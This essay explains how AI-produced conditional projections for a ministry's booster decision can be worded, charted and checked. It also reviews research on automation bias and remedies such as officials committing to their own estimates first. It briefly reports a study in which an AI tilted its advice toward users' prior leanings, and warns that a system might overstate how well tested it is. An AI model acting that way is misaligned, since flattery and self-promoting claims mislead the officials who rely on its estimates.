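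## Showing the branches in words, numbers and charts

In 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro. The chiefs privately put the chance at about 30%, but told Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the phrase expected people to read it as "not too good". Kennedy read it as encouragement and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to show how a sensible estimate can fail to reach the person who needs it. An AI system can fail to convey its estimates in the same way, even after somebody has tested and corrected every branch.

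### Words or numbers

The IPCC gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Budescu (2016) describes an experiment in which members of the public read sentences from IPCC reports. One group had the table of meanings, and the other saw the meaning next to each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". People without the adjacent numbers interpreted the words as much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

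Verma, Howgego and Padma report that the study covered more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Only 27% interpreted the phrases as the IPCC did. Adding numbers alongside the words raised that to 40% (FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*), so most people still misread them.

Pulling estimates towards 50% is especially bad for conditional projections because it shrinks the differences between branches. Without a new variant, the ministry's risk of overload is 10% under the broad policy and 25% under the targeted one. If the system wrote "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and readers moved each estimate halfway to 50%, they would take the risks to be 30% and 37.5%, halving the broad policy's apparent benefit from 15 points to 7.5.

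The choice of scale matters too. On the scale the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, "unlikely" covers 20% to 45%. The ministry's totals are 22% and 40%, so overload is "unlikely" under both policies and the wording doesn't show the difference between them. On the IPCC's scale, 22% is "unlikely" but 40% is "about as likely as not". An official who has worked with both scales could reasonably read "unlikely" in two ways.

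The simplest solution is to write the estimate as a number, such as "22%". A range in brackets after a word, as in "unlikely (20–45%)", shows what the word means but not what the system estimated. If a department's house style requires the word, the system can add it after the number.

### How finely to state a probability

Intelligence analysts have long resisted expressing probabilities as numbers. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, doubted that moving from 60% to 70% reflects anything more than a stronger gut feeling. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". If they are right, rounding off an estimate should lose no information.

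Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts of world events that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. They divided the probability scale into seven, three or two bands, rounded each forecast to the middle of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores. Seven bands correspond to a scale of probability words, three to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two to phrases such as "we assess", which suggest only that something is more likely than not. The table gives the median increase in the Brier score; a higher score means lower accuracy.

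| | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained individuals | Under 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Trained groups | 2% | 11% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 55% | 142% |

The vague scale made every group's forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

The superforecasters' percentages make the effect of rounding look larger than it is, because their Brier scores were so low. If a forecaster gives 1% to something that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven bands, raises the score to 0.005, which is about 50 times worse but still excellent. The study also covers questions that closed an average of 76 days after the forecast. Nobody has shown that AI systems can make such fine distinctions between policies.

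The ministry can easily calculate how much rounding matters. If the true probability is p and the system reports q, the expected Brier score rises by (p − q)². Reporting 20% instead of 22% adds 0.0004. Reporting "unlikely" on the US scale, which a reader might take as 32.5%, adds 0.011. If the 22% is typically wrong by 10 points, that error already adds about 0.01, so rounding to the nearest 5% is harmless by comparison, but rounding to a word roughly doubles the increase.

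Rounding can still change a decision. Rounding the ministry's risks to the nearest 5% gives 20% and 40%, which raises the campaign's apparent benefit from 18 points to 20. Ministers who wanted a cut of at least 20 points would then approve the campaign. The system should subtract the risks before rounding.

A decimal place, by contrast, adds false precision, though "22.4%" is no less accurate than "22%". Whole percentages are a reasonable compromise. About three-quarters of the forecasts in Friedman and colleagues' data were multiples of 5%, even though the forecasters could use any whole number.

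### Probability and confidence

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone would say so with high confidence. An adviser who knows nothing about a subject might also tell a minister "50%", but that estimate could change completely after a day's reading.

Official reports often confuse how likely a claim is with how good the evidence for it is. Friedman and colleagues cite the 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The report included a scale of probability words, but its key judgments used none of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the agencies disagreed about the claim's probability or the quality of the evidence.

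If ministers must make a decision today and care about average results, a shaky estimate of 22% justifies the same choice as a solid one. Confidence matters more for what they do next, because a shaky estimate makes it more worthwhile to wait, run a small trial or choose a policy that is easy to reverse.

People respond to statements of confidence, though perhaps too simply. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, participants saw a forecast as a set of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability, and decided whether to issue blankets for cold weather. They made more cautious decisions when the forecasters were less sure. When they had no information about confidence, they took more risk than was optimal. Some participants, however, either always or never issued blankets.

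The cautious choice is obvious in the blanket task but not in the ministry's case, where a cautious health minister might vaccinate everyone and a cautious finance minister might refuse to pay for it. So "low confidence" on its own is a poor warning. The system should state what the estimate is based on and what would change it, for example "only two of the 12 winters on record had a new variant, so the figures for a variant winter could change a lot".

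### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials may worry that giving a range will make the ministry look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another saw the number and a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The third saw the number and a statement that it was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower.

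| Average rating | Number only | With a range | With a vague caveat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the number (out of 7) | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Trust in the writers (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The range's effect on trust was too small to distinguish from zero, but the vague caveat clearly reduced trust in the number. That reaction may be sensible, because a reader who learns only that a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" cannot rule out a large error. In the second experiment, the caveat again reduced trust in the number but not in its source.

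These experiments were about present facts, and people may be less forgiving of forecasts that turn out wrong. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of England staff paper, reports a study in which 1,600 people forecast inflation in an invented economy, saw a central bank's forecast and revised their own. The bank's forecast was either a single line or a fan chart, in which shaded bands around a central line show how likely other outcomes are. Participants then learned that the bank's forecast had turned out wrong, and revised their own again.

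At first, the single line brought people's expectations marginally closer to the bank's than the fan chart did. After the miss, people's expectations moved away from the bank's forecast, especially if inflation had moved away from the bank's longer-term projection, but they moved considerably less with the fan chart. Agreeing with a forecast isn't quite the same as trusting the forecaster, but the result suggests that admitting uncertainty early has a slight disadvantage at first and a larger benefit later. The ministry will probably need that benefit, because even if its 22% is exactly right, hospitals will overflow in more than one in five winters under the broad policy, and each time somebody will say that the projection failed.

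### Whether officials use the range

Even when giving a range doesn't reduce trust, it may not help people judge how uncertain a number is. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. They seem to have noticed the range but paid little attention to its width.

Officials have a similar weakness. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, recruited at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme on enrolment. They then saw two hypothetical study results, with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none, and assigned probabilities again.

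Someone following the rules of probability would change their mind much less after seeing a wide interval than a narrow one. The participants adjusted too little for the difference in width. They ended up overconfident, with implied 95% ranges 31% narrower than they should have been, and they changed their minds more in response to good news than bad. Policymakers were no worse than researchers in these respects, so sending the briefing to an expert first won't necessarily help.

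Two changes to the presentation did help. People responded more to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. They also responded more to new information when they saw the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the probability, alongside the 95% interval. The second test used a warm-up question about temperature, so it is weaker evidence about policy. An AI system can make both changes with little extra effort by giving the number of past winters behind an estimate and two ranges instead of one.

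### Showing the difference itself

The ranges that most briefings show are often the wrong ones. Suppose the ministry's estimates of 22% and 40% each have a standard error of 10 points, meaning that errors of about that size are typical. The 95% ranges, roughly two standard errors either way, are 2–42% for the broad policy and 20–60% for the targeted one. On a bar chart, the error bars would overlap for more than half their length, and many readers would conclude that the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two policies.

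That conclusion would be wrong if the errors go together. If the virus is nastier than the system thinks, or the hospitals have fewer staff, the true risk is higher under both policies. Five runs of the ministry's model, each with a different plausible set of assumptions, might look like this:

| Run | Broad | Targeted | Cut in risk (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 28% | 20 |
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 16 |
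| 3 | 22% | 42% | 20 |
| 4 | 29% | 44% | 15 |
| 5 | 36% | 55% | 19 |
| Average | 22% | 40% | 18 |

The risk ranges from 8% to 36% under the broad policy and from 28% to 55% under the targeted policy, so the ranges overlap. But in every run, the risk is 15 to 20 percentage points lower under the broad policy.

The standard error of a difference depends on the correlation r between the two errors:

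SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is √(100 + 100 − 180) = √20, or about 4.5 points. The 95% range for the 18-point cut is then 9 to 27 points, well above zero. If the errors were unrelated, the standard error would be 14 points and the range would run from 10 points worse to 46 points better. Readers can't tell which range is right from two separate error bars, because the chart doesn't show the correlation.

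The system therefore has to calculate the difference itself. It should run both policies on the same assumptions, subtract within each run and summarise the differences. It can't assume a high correlation, because some errors affect only one policy, such as a wrong guess about how many 30-year-olds will turn up for a booster. If such errors lowered the correlation to 0.5, the standard error would be 10 points and the range would include zero. A language model that estimates each policy in a separate session adds another such error, because its answers vary from session to session.

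A clear difference may still not settle the decision. Suppose ministers think the campaign is worth its cost only if it cuts the risk by more than 17 points. With an estimated cut of 18 points and a standard error of 4.5, the campaign almost certainly reduces the risk, but the chance that the cut exceeds 17 points is only about 59% (assuming a normal distribution). A chart for ministers should show the cut as one bar with its range, and mark both zero and 17.

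### Bands, lines and trees

Charts of anything that changes over time, such as weekly admissions, usually use either shaded bands or separate lines. McMahon and colleagues first compared six formats with 300 members of the public and 75 experts. Fan charts did best overall. About half of the public and 80% of the experts could use one to judge how likely inflation was to fall in a given range. About 42% of the public could do so with either box plots or speedometer-style dials.

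A single line was the easiest to understand and the most misleading. It doesn't show uncertainty, but half of the public thought it meant there was little uncertainty. Plotting each forecaster's prediction as a dot caused the same confusion. The dots show how much the forecasters disagree, but forecasters who agree can all be wrong.

Bands hide clusters, which is a weakness when showing branches. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 440 people climate forecasts as bands, as 22 separate lines or as nine lines chosen to represent the 22. The forecasts were evenly spread, bell-shaped, split into two clusters or left as the climate models had produced them. Participants had to pick the matching pattern.

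People who saw the 22 lines usually gave the most correct answers. The biggest gap was for evenly spread forecasts, where they scored 64 percentage points higher than people who saw a chart with two bands. People who saw bands tended to assume a bell curve and a narrower range of plausible outcomes. The answer options in the main test were themselves drawn as lines, which may have favoured the line charts. When the options were dots for a single year, people who saw the lines still appeared to do better, but the result was less certain.

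People sometimes predict more accurately from a chart of a few forecasts than from a chart of all of them. *Striking a Balance* (2024) used real forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths, with the name of the disease removed, and asked people to predict deaths four weeks ahead. The best chart grouped the forecasts into eight clusters by their final values and showed one line from each. Compared with a chart of all the forecasts, it cut the average error by 16% in an experiment with 695 people and 11% in a second with 389. People were also less surprised by the actual outcome. But they didn't trust charts of all or a few of the forecasts more than charts with bands, so a ministry can't choose a chart by asking officials which one they trust.

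Drawing one line per cluster can give outliers too much weight, a problem neither experiment examined. If one of 40 forecasts is an outlier, it gets one of the eight lines, and a reader who counts lines will give it a weight of 12.5% instead of 2.5%. When branches have agreed probabilities, it seems better to draw lines in proportion to them. With a 30% chance of a variant, a chart of 20 simulated winters would have six with the variant and 14 without. Each line should show one complete winter, because averages hide peaks. The system also shouldn't fade the unlikely lines. Zou and colleagues found in a second experiment that making outlying lines very faint narrowed the range people saw.

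The choice of what to plot on the vertical axis also affects how people perceive risk. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) tested 34 ways of showing people the same death figures. Cumulative totals, which can only go up, consistently made people feel at greater risk. The ministry should plot the number of beds in use each week, with a line marking the capacity of 9,000.

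For a yes-or-no outcome such as overload, a frequency tree may be clearer than any of these charts. It turns the percentages into counts and splits them at each uncertain event:

- Out of 1,000 winters like this one, 300 have a new variant. Hospitals overflow in 150 of these under the broad policy and 225 under the targeted one.
- The other 700 have no new variant. Hospitals overflow in 70 of these under the broad policy and 175 under the targeted one.
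- Altogether, hospitals overflow in 220 winters under the broad policy and 400 under the targeted one.

The tree keeps the 30% chance of a variant separate from the risks within each branch, as the two are easy to mix up in a sentence. It also shows more clearly than the percentages that most of the overloads the campaign prevents (105 out of 180) are in winters without a variant. The campaign is more likely to prevent an overload in any one variant winter, but winters without a variant are more common. There is little evidence for using trees in this kind of briefing, though, because the chart experiments above didn't include them.

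### What central banks did about fan charts

Central banks have had the most public argument about these choices. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop fan charts and publish alternative scenarios. The Bank accepted all his recommendations, according to the news service MNI. In May 2025 a Bank official acknowledged that relying on a central forecast had risked suggesting more certainty than policymakers had. The newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank replaced its fan charts with three scenarios in March 2026.

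Most central banks have kept their fan charts, although scenarios are becoming more common. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, covers 25 central banks. About 45% of them published scenarios in 2025, up from about 25% before the pandemic, and nearly 75% still published fan charts.

The article distinguishes general uncertainty, which exists because the economy rarely follows the forecast, from specific uncertainty about an identifiable event such as a new tariff. Fan charts suit general uncertainty but show specific events badly. In 2020, for example, much depended on whether a COVID-19 vaccine would arrive in time, and a chart centred on the average of the two cases could describe a future that nobody expected. The ministry would have the same problem if peak demand under the targeted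 policy were likely to be about 10,000 beds with the variant and 7,000 without. The probability-weighted average of 7,900 is comfortably within capacity, but it is a poor guide to demand in either case.

Choosing scenarios draws attention to some risks at the expense of others, and somebody has to decide how severe to make them. Their outcomes also depend on how policymakers respond. In one of the article's examples, a shock that would have raised inflation by two points raises it by only one after interest rates go up, which could make the rate rise look unnecessary. The article suggests showing the scenario with and without the response. A ministry that might cancel routine operations in a bad winter could likewise show what would happen with and without the cancellations. Economists at a debate on the Bank of England's reforms also warned that scenarios could confuse the Bank's message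 (Central Banking's *Scenario analysis difficult to get right, say BoE watchers*).

Millard (2026), in *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, argues for using both scenarios and fan charts. He finds scenarios clearer for distinct risks that come with a story, and fan charts useful for general uncertainty. In a companion paper, *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, he defends fan charts based on past forecast errors but finds no convincing way to decide how far to skew them when the risks are mostly on one side. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the Bank of England's fan charts fairly well calibrated for inflation but less so for economic growth.

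Millard's division works well for the ministry. The variant is a specific event, so it gets its own branches. Everything else that could make the winter better or worse is general uncertainty, so each branch gets its own fan or set of lines. A single line per branch would repeat the mistake that fan charts were meant to prevent. *Presenting Uncertain Scenarios* warns that people who see one value per scenario fixate on the numbers and think the model is far more accurate than it is. McMahon and colleagues didn't test scenarios, so it is still unclear how well readers understand branches combined with fans or sets of lines.

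### A specimen briefing

The briefing below uses the ministry's figures, a campaign cost of 17 points and the correlation of 0.9. It assumes that past campaigns included some younger adults, so the broad policy doesn't differ much from what has been tried.

| Boosters this winter: all adults or only the over-65s? | |
| --- | --- |
| Choice | By 1 October, offer a free booster to every resident aged 18 or over (broad) or only to those over 65 (targeted), with appointments from 15 October. |
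| Outcome | Overload: patients outnumber staffed beds nationally on at least seven days between 1 December and the end of February. |
| Difference | The broad policy cuts the chance of overload by 18 points. The 95% range is 9 to 27 points, and the middle half is 15 to 21. |
| Is it worth the cost? | Ministers put the cost at 17 points of risk. The chance that the cut is bigger than that is only a little better than even. |
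| Chance of overload | 22% if broad (range 2–42%), 40% if targeted (range 20–60%). The ranges overlap because the same unknowns affect both policies. Use the difference to compare them. |
| If a new variant makes up half of samples by 15 December | 50% if broad, 75% if targeted. We put the chance of such a variant at 30%; credible estimates run from 10% to 50%. |
| If not | 10% if broad, 25% if targeted. |
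| A third option | Start with the over-65s and extend the offer if the variant appears: 34%. After costs, this beats the broad policy if the chance of a variant is below 33%. |
| Evidence | 12 past winters, only two of them with a new variant. The figures for a variant winter are the least reliable. |
| Assumptions | 9,000 staffed beds. At least half of invited adults book. Hospitals do not cancel routine operations. People mix as much as last winter. |
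| Signposts | If the variant reaches 5% of samples by 15 November, plan for a variant winter. If under a third of invited adults have booked by then, ask for new projections. |
| Expiry | Do not use this briefing to choose a policy after 1 October. |

The difference between the options comes before the levels because ministers are basing their choice on it. The third option, the hedge from earlier, is the best on these figures by a very small margin.

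A bad briefing can use the same estimates. Read down the left-hand column, it sounds fluent and fairly modest.

| Bad version | Fault |
| --- | --- |
| "Going broad this winter | No age group or start date, so nobody can check later whether the condition came about. |
| makes it unlikely that hospitals will struggle | "Struggle" has no threshold. On the US scale, overload is also "unlikely" under the targeted policy. |
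| (22.4%), | The decimal is false precision, because the figure depends on a rough 30% for the variant. |
| compared with 75% if we don't. | This compares an average over all winters with the other policy's worst branch. The matching figure is 40%. |
| The ranges overlap, so the benefit may not be real, | The range for the benefit itself is 9 to 27 points. The real doubt is whether it exceeds the cost. |
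| but we have high confidence in this assessment. | It is unclear whether this describes the probability or the evidence, and only two past winters had a new variant. |
| As always, things could turn out somewhat better or worse." | A caveat with no numbers can reduce trust, and it gives ministers nothing to plan with. |
| (Nothing further) | No third option, assumptions, signposts or expiry date. An official who finds this in November won't know that it is out of date. |

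## Keeping officials from deferring to the machine

A clear briefing can still be wrong, and its clarity may make officials less inclined to check it. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on something wrong in the output, such as approving the broad campaign because the briefing misstated the targeted policy's risk as 60% instead of 40%. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not raise it, as would happen if the briefing left out the option of starting with the over-65s and extending the offer later, and no official thought of it.

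*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured how often people miss errors and how often they accept false alarms. In it, 120 medical students prescribed medicines for nine simulated patients, with correct computer alerts, incorrect ones or none. In the simplest cases, students missed 38% fewer prescribing errors with correct alerts than with none, and 33% more with incorrect alerts. They accepted false alarms 66% of the time.

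If the system failed in one case in ten, it would still cut missed errors by about 31% overall (0.9 × 38 − 0.1 × 33), so these figures don't show that the students would be better off without it. *Automation*, which compared people's performance on identical events with and without a decision aid, found the same trade-off. The aid caused errors of omission but modestly improved performance when it worked properly.

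A tree of options looks complete, so officials can overlook possibilities it leaves out. Suppose a full list of reasons why hospitals might overflow gives a new variant 40%, flu 30%, staff shortages 20% and everything else 10%. If the list leaves out staff shortages, "everything else" should rise to 30%, but people don't raise it enough. Psychologists call this pruning bias. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. An official's experience therefore helps with missing branches but can't be relied on to correct for them.

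### How much officials defer

Some experiments on public-sector decisions have found no general deference to machines. In two of them, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they showed no sign of automation bias. But they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Researchers call this selective adherence. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) similarly reports that officials who deal directly with the public trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. In the ministry, an official who already favours the broad campaign might accept "22% against 40%" at once, but ask how the figures were produced if they were reversed.

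Experiments on security decisions show that people defer to AI to some extent, and that how much depends on what they know about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in ten seconds or less. Participants then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. When the recommendation came from the AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A moderate background may therefore be riskier than little or none, although these figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones.

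*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. The comparison covered only the easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of these trials and the cadets in 3.9%, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. Military training might explain the gap, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

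Experts can defer far more than that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
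| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Language models can have the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a state-of-the-art model gave them wrong diagnoses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on senior officials reading conditional projections.

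More reliable systems may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the ministry's system is right for three winters running, officials will probably check it less carefully in the fourth.

### Ignoring good advice

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down a passenger plane, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

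Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The analysis covers 1,592 trials by the public, which is about the total number of easy trials in which they received AI advice (702 people × 5 trials × 45%). The analysis therefore seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the correct advice.

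Forecasting trials give a better idea of what people lose by ignoring the machine. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. Those who had a leading model of the time were 24–28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Even an assistant told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often such events usually happen) improved accuracy. When the researchers excluded one unusual question that strongly affected the results, the leading model improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident assistant by 29%.

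With stronger models, people may add little or nothing to a forecast. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared models with 346 experienced managers and three trained investors at predicting which Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. Rank correlations with the actual results ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 for the human forecasts and reached 0.74 for the best model. Teams of people and AI did no better than that model alone.

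An average can hide large differences in how people use AI. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had 77 people forecast live Polymarket questions and sorted those who had AI into three groups by how they worked with it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so someone who always answers 50% scores 25.

| | People | Average score |
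| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |

The people with AI averaged about 13.5 overall, barely better than those without. The nine who used it to check a guess did worse than if they had always answered 50%. According to Ming's notes, they used the model to support their own reasoning instead of to challenge it. The nine who argued with the model nearly matched the market's 3.5, but they also scored higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing other people's perspectives. Because the pilot was small and Ming did not assign people to these approaches, it can't show that teaching officials to argue with the system would improve their forecasts.

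How much weight an official should give the system depends on the size of each one's errors and whether they tend to make the same ones. If H is her typical error, A is the system's and r is the correlation between them, the best weight on the system is:

w = (H² − rHA) / (H² + A² − 2rHA)

Suppose an official's estimates are typically wrong by 20 points and the system's by 10. If their errors are unrelated, the best combination gives the system's estimate 80% of the weight and has a typical error of 8.9 points, slightly better than the system alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the system's estimate should get 100% of the weight, and the official's adds nothing. An official who has read the same reports as the system, or has already seen its answer, is likely to share its errors. She is most useful when she knows something the system doesn't, such as that two hospitals plan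 to close wards in January.

### Fluent explanations and stated confidence

Asking an AI system to explain its answer, a common safeguard, often makes people trust the answer more whether or not it is right. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites evidence that explanations lead users to overestimate the models' accuracy. Fluent answers can also make readers overestimate their own understanding. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling they understood the material well, although they had learned the least.

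Explanations help when they make the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An official can quickly check a frequency tree by adding 150 overloads to 70 and confirming that the broad policy leads to 220 in 1,000 winters, but she would need days to verify a paragraph about why immunity is waning. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which splitting a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions made it easier for people to check and correct. The ministry's system could likewise let officials change the number of staffed beds from 9,000 to 8,500 and see how each branch changes.

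Stated confidence affects some people more than others. In the aircraft experiments, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the recommendation came from a source described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when the source was described as still undergoing testing. Comparable members of the public changed theirs almost equally often in the two cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description the cadets responded to had no bearing on its accuracy. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are usually honest, but it becomes dangerous when a system can describe its own work as well tested.

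Officials may also misjudge how much weight to give verbal forecasts such as "more likely." *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied how people respond to verbal advice from an algorithm they can't inspect. Its results suggest that people may stick too closely to their first view, give weight to confidence, and treat advice that confirms their view differently from advice that contradicts it. A numerical estimate with a record of past errors gives officials some basis for deciding how far to trust it.

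### Remedies

#### The official's own estimate first

Researchers call techniques that interrupt automatic acceptance of a machine's advice "cognitive forcing". The best known is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing methods failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

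Officials could also end up using the AI to confirm a guess, as some people in Ming's study did. The official should therefore write down both her estimate and what would change her mind. At the ministry, she could take a few minutes to record the chance of a variant, the risk of overload under each policy, and one fact that would make her switch. Even if her estimates are poor, people can later use them to tell whether she was thinking independently, which they can't tell from the final decision alone.

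#### The strongest case against the preferred branch

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an experiment in which asking people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced overreliance, compared with the usual explanations. People often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome.

The official should write the first version of the counterargument herself, because one from the system is another fluent text she could accept without scrutiny. If she then wants the system's version, she should ask for it before telling the system which policy she prefers. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which the AI framed its advice in a way that favoured users' first inclinations.

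Withholding the answer altogether goes too far. Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked questions but never gave answers. Those who would otherwise have copied the answer scored 14.9, no better than people without AI, and users rated the experience at about 1 or 2 out of 10. Nine of the 30 (30%) reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with nine of 42 (21%) in the main study, a difference that could easily be chance.

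#### Several models' disagreement

Showing a second system's estimate gives officials a reason to question the first. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts for a municipal task and then received advice, in some rounds from two AI systems. When they saw both systems' advice, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate and split the rest between the two systems. If an official began at 40% and the systems gave 20% and 27%, weighting all three equally would put her final estimate at 29%.

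That shows people use the second estimate, but not that the disagreement makes them better at spotting errors. The extra run adds little expense, but agreement between systems is weak reassurance if they rely on the same sources. A second model is most useful if officials give it the ministry's question but not the first model's branches, since it might include an option that the first left out.

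#### Delayed display

The first remedy already includes a delay, because the official has to write her estimate before the system shows its own. There seems to be little reason to add a delay without asking her to write anything, since the department would have no record of whether she spent the time thinking about hospitals or doing something else. Nobody seems to have tested delay alone on policy projections.

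#### A track record beside each figure

The cadets' response to the labels suggests that trained readers would use a track record, but a summary such as "correct in 19 of 20 tests" could encourage them to stop checking. The briefing should therefore describe the system's worst miss as well as its typical error in comparable tests. This adds almost no reading time, but somebody has to keep the record. No one has yet tested whether including the worst miss reduces errors in a ministry.

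#### Warnings, training and accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias before they used an automated system reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing what the system didn't flag). Working in pairs reduced neither, so a second signature on the briefing may add little if both officials start from the same document. The better check on omissions is to have a colleague list the options before seeing the tree.

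Making people accountable isn't reliable either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots they would be accountable for their performance on simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people.

A footer reading "Officials remain responsible for all decisions" mostly serves to assign blame. Van de Laar rightly argues in *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?* that policymakers, unlike AI, can be held accountable. But an official who signs 40 projections a week with no time to check them is responsible for errors she had little chance of catching. If a department wants its officials to exercise judgement, it has to give them time to do so and permission to delay a briefing.

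### What officials gain by doing the work

Most of these remedies make officials do work that the system could have done for them. Harford's argument for taking part in scenario planning applies here too: someone who asks a language model for an essay misses what they would have learned by drafting it. He also mentions research by Tetlock, Mellers and Arkes showing that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

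The tournament research is about people who make numerical forecasts and later learn how accurate their forecasts were. It doesn't show that a scenario workshop has the same effect, and if anything it supports asking officials to write down their own probabilities. The finding that fluent assistance teaches people little is closer to Harford's point, because it suggests that reading a finished set of branches is a poor way to learn how the hospitals might fail.

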